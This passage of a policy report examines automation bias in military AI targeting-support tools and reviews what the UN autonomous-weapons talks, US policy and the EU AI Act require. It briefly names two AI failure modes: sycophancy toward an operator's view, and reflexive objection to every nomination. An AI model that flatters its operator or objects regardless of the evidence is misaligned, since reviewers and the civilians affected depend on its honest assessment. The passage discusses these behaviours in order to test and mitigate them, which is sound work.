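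Design also cannot compensate for an impossible workload. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if reviewers had no reasonable chance to verify Lavender's nominations, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

Frequent warnings can lose their effect. After American regulators found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, the company recalled two million cars in December 2023 and made the alerts more prominent. The regulators opened a new investigation four months later, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say the effect of the changes is unclear. A force could block a file only for serious conflicts, such as a clinic at the coordinates of a supposed command post, and track how often each type of warning leads staff to correct a file. It should redesign or remove warnings that almost never do.

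Training against sycophancy can also make a model object to nominations regardless of what the file contains. Objecting to every nomination is as uninformative as approving every one. The framing test can detect reflexive objection if the force counts answers that move away from the operator's view separately from those that move towards it. Similarly, a tool required to search for evidence of civilian status must be able to report that it found none.

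Reminding reviewers that the tool makes mistakes may increase algorithm aversion. If they then ignore its nominations, the force misses some fighters, but if they ignore its warning that a building is a school, children may die. The warning should therefore include evidence that reviewers can inspect themselves, such as a photograph of the playground, and distrust of the software should not be enough to lift a block on a strike.

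### What existing rules require

Existing rules mostly call for awareness and training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, commits supporting states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI systems and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. It does not specify how to measure whether the training works.

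The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced a broader clause. Under the expert group's draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a state "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible. It should also provide understandable interfaces and test systems in realistic simulations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots described automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control. But the draft covers only autonomous weapons, not tools that merely advise.

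The text became weaker in 2026. In August, the ICRC (2026) noted that the July draft still required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to its chair, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls that report "significantly watered down".

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The published accounts of the deletions do not mention the automation-bias clause, so it is uncertain whether that clause was also deleted.

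November's review conference made none of these requirements binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The instrument has no settled content or legal status, and any state can block it.

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons relies on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, according to the Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. Because the directive concerns weapon systems, it probably doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. People who use that software must still take feasible precautions under the Law of War Manual.

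The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, but it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk civilian system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for placing this duty on the provider, because the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. They recommend that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

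They also consider the duty hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the correct decision would have been. An armed force that copied Article 14 would have the same difficulty with real nominations, but it would know the correct decision for the false ones it had inserted itself.
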